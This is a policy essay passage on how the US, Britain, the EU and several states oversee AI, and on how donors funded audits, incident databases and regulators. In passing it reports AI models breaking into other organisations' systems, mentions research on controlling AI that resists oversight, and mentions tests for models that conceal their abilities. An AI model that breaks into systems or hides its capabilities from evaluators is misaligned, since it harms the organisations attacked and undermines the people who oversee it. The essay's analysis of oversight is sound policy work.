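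Fairness did lose its place, but mainly because federal policy changed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". NIST instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". That July, the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from the risk framework. People worried about extinction had not demanded these changes, and the new agreement also dropped "AI safety", their own preferred term.

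In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department said the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

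NIST's budget plans also favour security over fairness. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The centre's priorities would include cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The proposed increase for AI is $17.0 million, the same as the centre's increase, so the laboratory that tests face recognition would apparently get none of it.

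Britain comes closer to what the signatories feared. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to examine the most advanced models, and its original plans included harms to society such as bias. In February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. The institute still went on to study some present harms to ordinary users, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

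The British decision removed bias from the institute's remit, but the Information Commissioner's Office still enforces data-protection law and the Equality and Human Rights Commission still enforces discrimination law. Unlike them, the institute has no power to punish a company or compel it to hand over a model. Someone harmed by biased software therefore lost access to the government's best AI testers but can still turn to regulators with legal powers.

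By 2026 some of the groups were making joint demands. In September, Public Citizen joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. But the letter's minimum requirements all concerned advanced AI and didn't cover discrimination, so a consumer group that supported every demand could still need a separate campaign about hiring software.

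### Who can silence the testers?

Political control threatens both kinds of work. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The centre did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press revealed in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026). Its mission, as published by NIST, includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

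A body that promotes an industry has a reason to play down its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. Several lawmakers now want to make the centre a regulator.

### Both jobs in Brussels

The European Union has gone furthest toward covering both kinds of risk in one law. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems used by EU bodies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces some rules for products whose maker developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search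 engines.

The Commission counts threats to fundamental rights, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. In principle, the same officials can therefore question a developer about both discrimination and a model that escapes its controls, although the code of practice does not include rights in its list of named risks.

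Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate these developers, order changes and impose fines. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that companies must now hand over information on request and, where necessary, give access to their models. NIST has never had such a power. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

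The office has a very small staff for its duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 employees in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. An earlier official reply had put the safety team at more than 40, mostly people with technical backgrounds. The Commission wants to add 38 enforcement staff if the 2027 budget allows.

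The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if all 38 new employees joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 staff.

Such shortages force officials to choose which duties to put first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for preventing a catastrophe, but it would leave less time for the office's other duties, such as checking that a chatbot on a large platform identifies itself as AI.

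National authorities will handle most of the work on discrimination, and they will start later. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2, 2027. The duties that matter most to rejected job applicants will therefore apply 16 months after enforcement against frontier developers began. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028.

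The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and arrangements for checking products weren't ready, although the delay looks like displacement. High-risk systems come from companies in many industries, so overseeing them takes more inspectors, standards and testing bodies than overseeing the few frontier developers. The Commission also began enforcing the act's bans, which cover present harms such as unfair social scoring, on the same day as the frontier rules.

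The EU already shares some parts of this system. Citizens and businesses can complain to the AI Office, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it securely. A panel of 60 independent experts advises both the office and the national authorities. The act also lets equality bodies get the documents that companies keep about high-risk systems. The Commission admits that enforcement will depend on whether member states give their authorities adequate resources.

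### Frontier duties in the states

California, New York and Illinois chose separate laws for frontier models. California's SB 53 divides oversight among existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports. The Attorney General enforces the law's penalties, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The Department of Technology can advise lawmakers on which companies the law should cover, according to the California Assembly analysis.

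Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it scatters the duties and gives no dedicated regulator binding authority. Another agency, the Civil Rights Department, has the main responsibility for policing discrimination by hiring software. It enforces the state's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025. The Attorney General is the main enforcer active in both fields.

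New York's RAISE Act borrows much of its text from California's law (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. The state has already opened registration for these developers, according to The Paypers. Officials will therefore have a list of the companies the law covers. The lack of such a list was one of the main problems with New York City's hiring audits. In Illinois, the Department of Human Rights handles discrimination by employers' AI, while the state's new frontier law will rely heavily on independent auditors.

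These states have separate regulators for the two kinds of risk, but they can still share other parts of oversight. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside checks of AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for organisations that assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI complies with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Such a registry could cover auditors of both hiring software and frontier developers, because conflicts of interest work in much the same way in both jobs.

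In California, people have also carried ideas from one field to the other. Contributors to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which lawmakers based SB 53, included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had helped develop bias audits and model cards, and Sarah Cen, who had criticised New York's bias-audit law. Newsom's 2026 expert group included Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office's work on a proposed AI Bill of Rights, and Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. These overlaps in membership are stronger evidence of influence than a shared vocabulary, though they don't show which ideas came from whom.

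### What California needs to check companies' claims

*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, presents SB 53's reliance on disclosure as an answer to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act before they understand a risk may entrench bad rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure should produce that evidence, provided officials can verify it.

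To do so, California has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety plans must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues also want more outside evaluators and more information about serious incidents. They think the state must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might then advance extremely quickly.

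Qualified people are hard to find, and California has to recruit from the same small group as the companies it oversees. One member of the report's writing group, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state some of the expertise it needs. But another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

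Verification also takes expensive computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models, and OpenAI paid for them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is to certify its independent verifiers by 2028. Verifiers that can't afford this much computing will have to accept it from the companies they are checking.

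California officials want to go beyond disclosure. The recommendations that Newsom released on November 18 would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Officials now mainly have to check whether a company kept its promises, but these proposals would also require them to judge what it should have promised, which takes considerably more expertise.

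John Bailey, who compared the three state laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks compulsory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Hugging Face attack weakens the case for requiring only transparency, since California's reporting rules didn't cover it. But the speed of change he warns about is a good reason for regulators to hire technical staff before writing detailed standards.

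### A regulator in the Commerce Department

The Trump administration has so far relied on a voluntary accord with frontier developers. On December 3, 2026, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord isn't binding, so there is no automatic penalty for missing a deadline.

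Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
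| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covered issues beyond frontier safety, such as the disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs.

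The new regulator would oversee few of the systems that bias auditors study. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A scoring tool like COMPAS used a tiny fraction of that. The SAFE AI Act could still help some victims of ordinary harm, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

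A lack of money could limit any of these regulators. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of a proposal to require checks before release warned that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. They also pointed out that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

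If the government placed six evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, in each of five companies, and each evaluator cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $9 million a year. That is most of the centre's $11.0 million budget, and it doesn't include computing. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

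The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The centre would need some of that time to hire and train enough evaluators.

### One regulator or several?

A single regulator could make better use of scarce experts. Someone who understands how language models work can help investigate both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and an agent that breaks into another company. AI companies would have to explain their systems to only one agency, which might notice connections that two would miss. It could also act on cases that are hard to classify, such as a fault that hurts a few users at first but might later become much more dangerous.

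The advantages of a single regulator are greatest when both kinds of harm come from the same companies and models. They are much smaller for hiring software, which thousands of employers use and which often has no connection to a frontier developer. An employment regulator already knows the law, employers' usual excuses and the people who bring complaints. It would gain little from joining an office that handles secret tests for biological weapons risks, and victims might find that office harder to approach.

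Britain's experience with banks is a warning against a single regulator, although the British regulator neglected the risk of disaster, while civil-rights groups feared neglect of everyday harms. Until 2013, the Financial Services Authority both protected customers from unfair treatment and watched for dangers to the banks themselves. In its 2011 report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, the authority acknowledged that before the crisis it had paid too little attention to the bank's capital and liquidity and had given customer protection a higher priority. Parliament split the authority in two and required the new regulators to coordinate.

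An AI regulator could neglect either kind of risk. Rejected applicants and angry customers can complain every day, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to demand attention. But after an alarming incident, or under leaders who rank extinction above everything else, the regulator could neglect everyday harms instead. Separate teams with their own budgets and legal duties would guard against both kinds of neglect better than a general instruction to consider all risks.

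An agency that handles only one kind of risk can still be weakened by a government that opposes its work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has never had to divide its staff between discrimination and frontier AI, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning policies that put a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. The commission then moved to close pending complaints of that kind. Impact ratios are designed to detect this sort of discrimination, so the order weakened federal enforcement against biased hiring software without moving any investigators to work on catastrophic risk.

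Two or more regulators that share some tools would probably work better than one. They could use one register of auditors, common rules on conflicts of interest, and a single office that receives incident reports and passes them to the right team. Staff with rare technical skills could work for several agencies. Each regulator would still need its own budget, its own authority to investigate, and leaders whom the others can't overrule.

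## Did catastrophic-risk funders neglect this work, and did that leave a gap?

Legislatures pay for regulators, but many of the outsiders who check AI systems depend on donations. Two of the main organisations that recommend grants to donors concerned with AI catastrophe publish lists of the grants those donors make. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

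### What the grants paid for

In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to help the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintain its AI Incident Database. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, although the database covers biased software as well as safety failures.

Open Philanthropy gave almost $17 million to OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for audits. That is about 170 times the grant for the incident database. OpenMined's programs let an outsider query a company's AI system without seeing or copying it, as its *for AI Auditors* explains. The first of the three grants was $28,320 for research on privacy technology and AI safety. Good Ventures' *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits* records a second grant of $6 million in September 2023. Good Ventures also lists a later grant of $10,943,400 over two years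 for testing frontier models with the help of secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy also funded research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The grant was $615,000 over two years (Good Ventures, *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*). A company could use such a proof to show that an answer came from the model under audit while keeping the model's weights secret. That might prevent the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues' probes struggled to detect. A separate Open Philanthropy call for research proposals, which had closed by April 2025, covered verifiable audits and better access for outside evaluators.

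Coefficient Giving then helped fund Brundage's think tank, AVERI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn named eight donors, including an AI insurance company. Brundage wrote that no donor had provided a majority, so Coefficient can't have given more than $3.75 million of the $7.5 million. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also offered AVERI free use of their models.

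Donors can't fund regulators as directly, but they can pay for policy advice and tests. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* records $1,610,178 in March 2025 for a group whose work includes policy on testing AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $2,995,207 for GovAI, which later proposed the reforms to incident reporting, and $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the funder supported two sets of tests, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, and that national AI safety institutes have adopted such tests.

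The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made smaller grants. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $204,000 for METR and $251,000 for Apollo Research. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $548,000 for METR and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The closest to a documentation grant was $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which compares AI companies' safety practices.

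Foundations with other priorities also paid for accountability work. Ford Foundation's *Core support for computer scientists to provide technical support* records $200,000 in October 2024 for a University of Pennsylvania team that helps with civil-rights audits of AI. Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* describes audit-tool projects that Mozilla chose in 2023, including a plan by the Responsible AI Collaborative to publish checklists of AI risks because commercial auditors were keeping theirs confidential.

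| Component | From catastrophic-risk funders | From other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | OpenMined, $17.0 million; AVERI, up to $3.75 million; METR, $752,000 from SFF; University of Illinois, $615,000; Apollo Research, $251,000 | University of Pennsylvania, $200,000; Mozilla's audit tools |
| Documentation | AI Lab Watch, $371,000 | Partly covered by Mozilla's audit tools |
| Incident reporting | OAISIS, $251,000; AI Incident Database, $100,000 | Mozilla's support for the database's parent body |
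| Regulator capacity | Oxford, $5.4 million; GovAI, $3.0 million; SeedAI, $1.6 million | Policy groups such as the AI Now Institute, $500,000 |

The table lists each grant under the component it matches most closely, though many of the recipients also do other work. It includes only a selection of grants, so the rows don't add up to everything a funder gave for each component.

### Small grants from large budgets

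Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. SeedAI's grant equalled about 0.5% of the 2025 figure.

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The $100,000 for the incident database was equivalent to about 0.2% of that, and the $6 million for OpenMined to 13%. In that year, at least, Open Philanthropy gave OpenMined's part of accountability infrastructure a high priority and the incident database a very low one.

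These percentages are rough because the totals cover slightly different things. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which relies on public lists, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving on AI safety at about $400 million across 226 grants. The average grant was therefore about $1.8 million, or 18 times what the incident database had received. Coefficient also funds other causes, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in total giving for 2025.

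In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which was set up to help humanity survive, added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track to its main track, each with its own evaluators. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* explains that these values can look left-wing or right-wing and so lose out when evaluators seek a consensus. It also describes making AI serve both values as "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity", which is close to the shared-capacity claim.

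The Fairness Track's evaluators recommended $2.26 million of the $19.01 million in the 2024 round, or 12%. In 2025 they recommended $1.8 million of $34.33 million, or 5%. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million that year. SFF had expected each track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million. Evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, so the split reflects his preferences as well as the quality of the applications.

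Applicants that asked for consideration under fairness received $14.31 million in 2025, more than the 5% figure suggests, because evaluators could support applications from any track. Three-quarters of that money went to applicants that had also asked for consideration under freedom. However, a request for consideration under fairness is a poor guide to whether a project involves audits. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million, or 86% of that year's money, went to AI work of some kind.

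The largest commitment from other foundations comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed to its AI portfolio in 2025. The money also has to cover the arts, work, education and democracy. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes separate grants that support the coalition's aims.

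The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the Humanity AI coalition's first pooled grants, from May 2026. The AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Partnership on AI and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, received $500,000 each. Data & Society is leading a $3 million project to give communities a say in how people build and use AI. Other grants went to journalism, universities and a group that uses art to change how people remember the past. The coalition set aside $10 million for a later open call.

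### What the lists leave out

No public list shows which applicants were rejected. The Responsible AI Collaborative may have asked Open Philanthropy for more money after 2023 and been refused, or it may never have asked. Some groups that work on present harms may not have applied because, like Müller and Spielkamp, they distrust donors who rank extinction above everything else. A missing grant could therefore reflect a funder's choice, a group's decision not to apply, or a project that nobody proposed.

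Coefficient doesn't publish every grant, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* says the total of Coefficient's non-public AI grants is unknown. Coefficient also advises more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. Its influence on accountability work could be larger than its published grants suggest.

SFF's lists have the opposite problem, because a recommendation isn't yet a payment. Of the $548,000 recommended for METR in 2025, $428,000 was a pledge to match other donors' gifts, which METR had to raise first. The grants were also for general support, so METR could have spent them on research rather than on reviews of AI companies.

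Grant labels also don't always show what a grant will make possible. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but a search for "audit" in a grant database would miss that contribution.

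### Nothing, too late, or to the wrong organisations?

The charge of neglect could mean that catastrophic-risk funders gave nothing, that they gave too late, or that they paid for new organisations focused on frontier AI when they should have supported existing ones. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

The first version is wrong. OpenMined alone received almost $17 million, and both METR and the incident database had support. At most, critics can say that some components received little money, especially documentation and incident reporting.

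The charge that these funders were late has more merit. Sean McGregor began the incident database in late 2018, and Open Philanthropy's grant came more than four years later. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, so people close to these funders had already identified the need. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to OpenMined in April 2022 and its first large one in September 2023. SFF created its Fairness Track six years after *Gender Shades*.

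The funders could reply that few companies had anything like a frontier model in 2020, and that no law required an audit of one. Coefficient wrote in 2025 that it had taken too long to act on the rising value of technical safety research, the kind of work it is best known for funding. It may therefore have been late to fund audits because it was slow in general, not because it thought little of accountability.

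But lateness is a serious charge by Coefficient's own reasoning. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. The same was true in 2020. An auditor who began training then would have had six years of experience when Anthropic and OpenAI started giving evaluators access.

The third version fits the record best. Coefficient says it now considers helping to create missing organisations part of its job. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is 1,600 times the incident database's grant. AVERI is also new, and METR and Apollo Research both specialise in frontier models.

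Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded projects without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". The funder also told applicants that familiarity with the ideas behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, although it expected many good applicants to disagree with its staff. A group that had spent ten years on biased welfare algorithms would therefore start at a disadvantage.

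SFF's record is more mixed. In 2024 it recommended $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies inequality; $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab; and $5,000 for Foxglove, which brings lawsuits over technology. These recommendations totaled $696,000, nearly as much as the $734,000 for METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.19 million for METR, SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab, while its clearest grant to a fairness researcher was $170,000 for Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell.

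The Fairness Track's evaluators in 2025 included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had compared the two research fields, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, so ignorance of AI ethics doesn't explain that shift. The evaluators' largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI.

Favouring frontier specialists is easier to defend for audits than for incident tracking. Frontier audits require secure access to a company and tests for abilities that hiring software doesn't have, so a new organisation may have been the quickest way to get them. AVERI also brought in experience from the older field by hiring McGregor. The incident database was left short of money even though it had already been recording both kinds of failure for years.

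### The funders' reasons

One defence of the funders is that the older tools didn't address catastrophe. This is convincing for the bias audits required in New York, which produced tables of selection rates, but much less so for incident reporting, because Coefficient's call for proposals gave "an AI incident tracking database" as an example of something it might fund. The call also mentioned incident-reporting protocols and third-party audits at frontier companies.

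A second defence is that other foundations were already paying for work on present harms. This is true, but the sums were modest, and Humanity AI made its first pooled grants only in May 2026. The two groups of donors also partly overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also contributed to a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, alongside Tallinn and several AI companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Coefficient could add that its own field is short of money. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

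Coefficient Giving also argues that policy groups benefit from varied donors, because a European group has more influence with visibly European support, and a conservative group with conservative support. Many of Coefficient's grantees want less than half their money from any one source. When a grantee sets the limit at half, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give one more. These are good reasons for Coefficient not to dominate the funding of an auditor or a policy group, but they don't explain why a group would receive nothing, or why the incident database would get $100,000 rather than $500,000.

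The most practical explanation is limited staff time, which Coefficient says is the main constraint on its impact. A small grant can take almost as much work to investigate as a large one. For new grantees, Coefficient's governance call preferred grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects should ideally go to other funders. A useful database with two or three editors could easily fall below that range.

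### Who should pay for the incident database?

McGregor (2026) appealed for sponsors in *Funding the AIID* on January 25, 2026, the day that call closed. The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November, they downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole collection, and in December the traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor wondered whether some of the users were AI agents.

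He didn't blame donors. He thought philanthropy was poorly suited to maintaining a project, though he invited anyone who disagreed to contact him. He still hoped foundations would help extend the database, for example with automated data collection or separate databases for particular kinds of incident. He wanted companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services to support its upkeep over the long term. One of them, Trustible, was to lead a one-year trial.

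Donors do sometimes pay for maintenance, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2023 grant, but McGregor's general point is sound. A donor can announce a new project and see what it produces, whereas an incident database needs editors and servers every year, and a successful year looks much like the one before. Anyone can also use the data without paying. When McGregor searched Google for the database's web address, he found that companies had bought all the advertisements, so they were benefiting from its audience without necessarily contributing to its costs.

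Sponsorship has its own risks, because sponsors would get early access to data and direct input into how the database develops, and they may have clients that appear in it. McGregor limited the trial to independent safety and compliance organisations, which excludes AI developers. A mixture of sponsorship, donations and public money would make it harder for any one funder to influence the record.

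### Would more money have closed the gap?

Even if funders neglected this work, their neglect explains today's gap only if more money would have bought capacity, that capacity would have carried over to frontier AI, and nobody else could have supplied it. If each condition had a 60% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance of all three being true would be about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

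Each condition can be partly true. The judgements below are inferences from the record of each component, because no study has tested what different grants would have achieved.

| Component | What could more money have bought? | Would it have carried over to frontier AI? | Who else supplied it? | How much of the gap does neglect explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Staff, tools and computing, but no right of access | Partly | AI companies, governments and other foundations supplied some | Some, mainly through late funding |
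| Documentation | Outside comparisons of system cards | Partly | Developers, later under legal duties | Very little |
| Incident reporting | Editors and better classification, but not companies' secrets | Largely | The OECD built an automatic monitor | Some of the weakness of the public record |
| Regulator capacity | Training, tests and policy research, but no legal powers | Partly | Legislatures, often inadequately | Little |

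Donors can clearly buy some auditing capacity. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years is about $464,000 per person per year, covering all costs. Donors could also have bought more independence, for instance by paying for the computing that OpenAI funded in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but they could not have made OpenAI widen that investigation.

Grants for bias audits would have helped catastrophic-risk work less than grants for audit tools. More money for bias audits in 2020 might have produced many more people who could calculate an impact ratio, but few who could test whether a model conceals its abilities. Money for software like OpenMined's, or for rules on auditors' independence, would have been useful in both fields.

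For documentation, the first condition isn't met, so the second hardly matters. Frontier developers write their own system cards and can afford to make them as thorough as they like. Donors could have paid more people to compare the cards and point out omissions, but the early gains from the Foundation Model Transparency Index didn't last.

Neglect is most plausible as an explanation for the weaknesses of the incident database. If an editor costs $100,000 a year, Open Philanthropy's grant would have paid for one editor for one year, and $1 million a year would have paid for ten. Ten editors could have worked through the many incidents whose technical causes nobody had classified, although press reports would often have lacked the details they needed. The OECD's monitor, with its duplicate entries, was only a partial substitute.

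But a richer database wouldn't have included OpenAI's irregular activity in May 2026. Including it would have required a whistleblower, a more candid company or a reporting duty that covered near misses. SFF's support for OAISIS may have done more for this problem than the same money spent on editors, though there is no direct evidence either way.

Grants can do the least for regulators. Coefficient expected its 2026 giving for AI to be about 90 times the budget of the US government's centre for testing frontier models, but no foundation can give such a centre the power to demand a company's records. Donors can help train the people it hires. Open Philanthropy, for example, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. Donors can also help develop tests, such as Cybench and LAB-Bench. This kind of help has limits,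 as New York City's consumer department often failed to use the technical advice it already had.

### Other causes of the gap

Companies probably stay silent about incidents more because they fear liability than because grants are scarce. If a company withholds a report because it could be used in a lawsuit, hiring more editors at a non-profit won't change that decision. Missing legal powers are a similar obstacle, as the gaps in California's reporting law and New York City's audit law showed.

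Industry opposition helped keep those powers weak, for example in the 2024 dispute over Scott Wiener's vetoed California bill. Catastrophic-risk donors took part in that dispute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest recommendation that year was $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored the bill. Some of the money may have arrived after the veto, and more money might have achieved a better result, but the case shows that well-funded advocates can still lose.

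Scarce expertise is a harder cause to separate from neglect. Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge an auditor needs, and that AI companies often hire those who do. Coefficient Giving likewise says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Higher salaries can attract some qualified people immediately, but training more takes years. Open Philanthropy did fund a lot of training. One course provider it supported, BlueDot Impact, had taught more than 4,500 people by October 2025. If more of that money had gone into training auditors, the shortage might now be less severe, so funders' earlier choices could have caused some of it.

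Partisan politics has clearly affected policy in Washington. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws before his administration had proposed a national standard, and his order on disparate impact weakened the enforcement of discrimination law. Donors had some influence too. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy weren't a good fit for Good Ventures, and it looked for other donors to support them. If fewer conservatives argued for audits and stronger regulators as a result, that was a funding gap, but a very different one from neglecting people who study biased software.

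Demand for accountability has also been low because nobody made companies pay for it. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers could change this by requiring an audit before they insure, invest in or buy from an AI company. An insurer that checks developers against its standards needs auditors whether or not foundations are interested. Commercial demand could eventually provide far more money than philanthropy, but it will favour the risks that insurers have to pay for.

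The events of 2026 give a rough test of how much funding matters. Coefficient's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to almost triple in 2026. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much deeper access. METR and Apollo Research, which SFF had both funded in 2024, were ready to use it, which suggests that earlier grants helped to create capable evaluators. But the companies offered that access only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the attacks probably did more than the grants to persuade them. Some donors responded to the same events. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* (2026), a call for proposals on human control of AI and open governance, describes that summer as a wake-up call.
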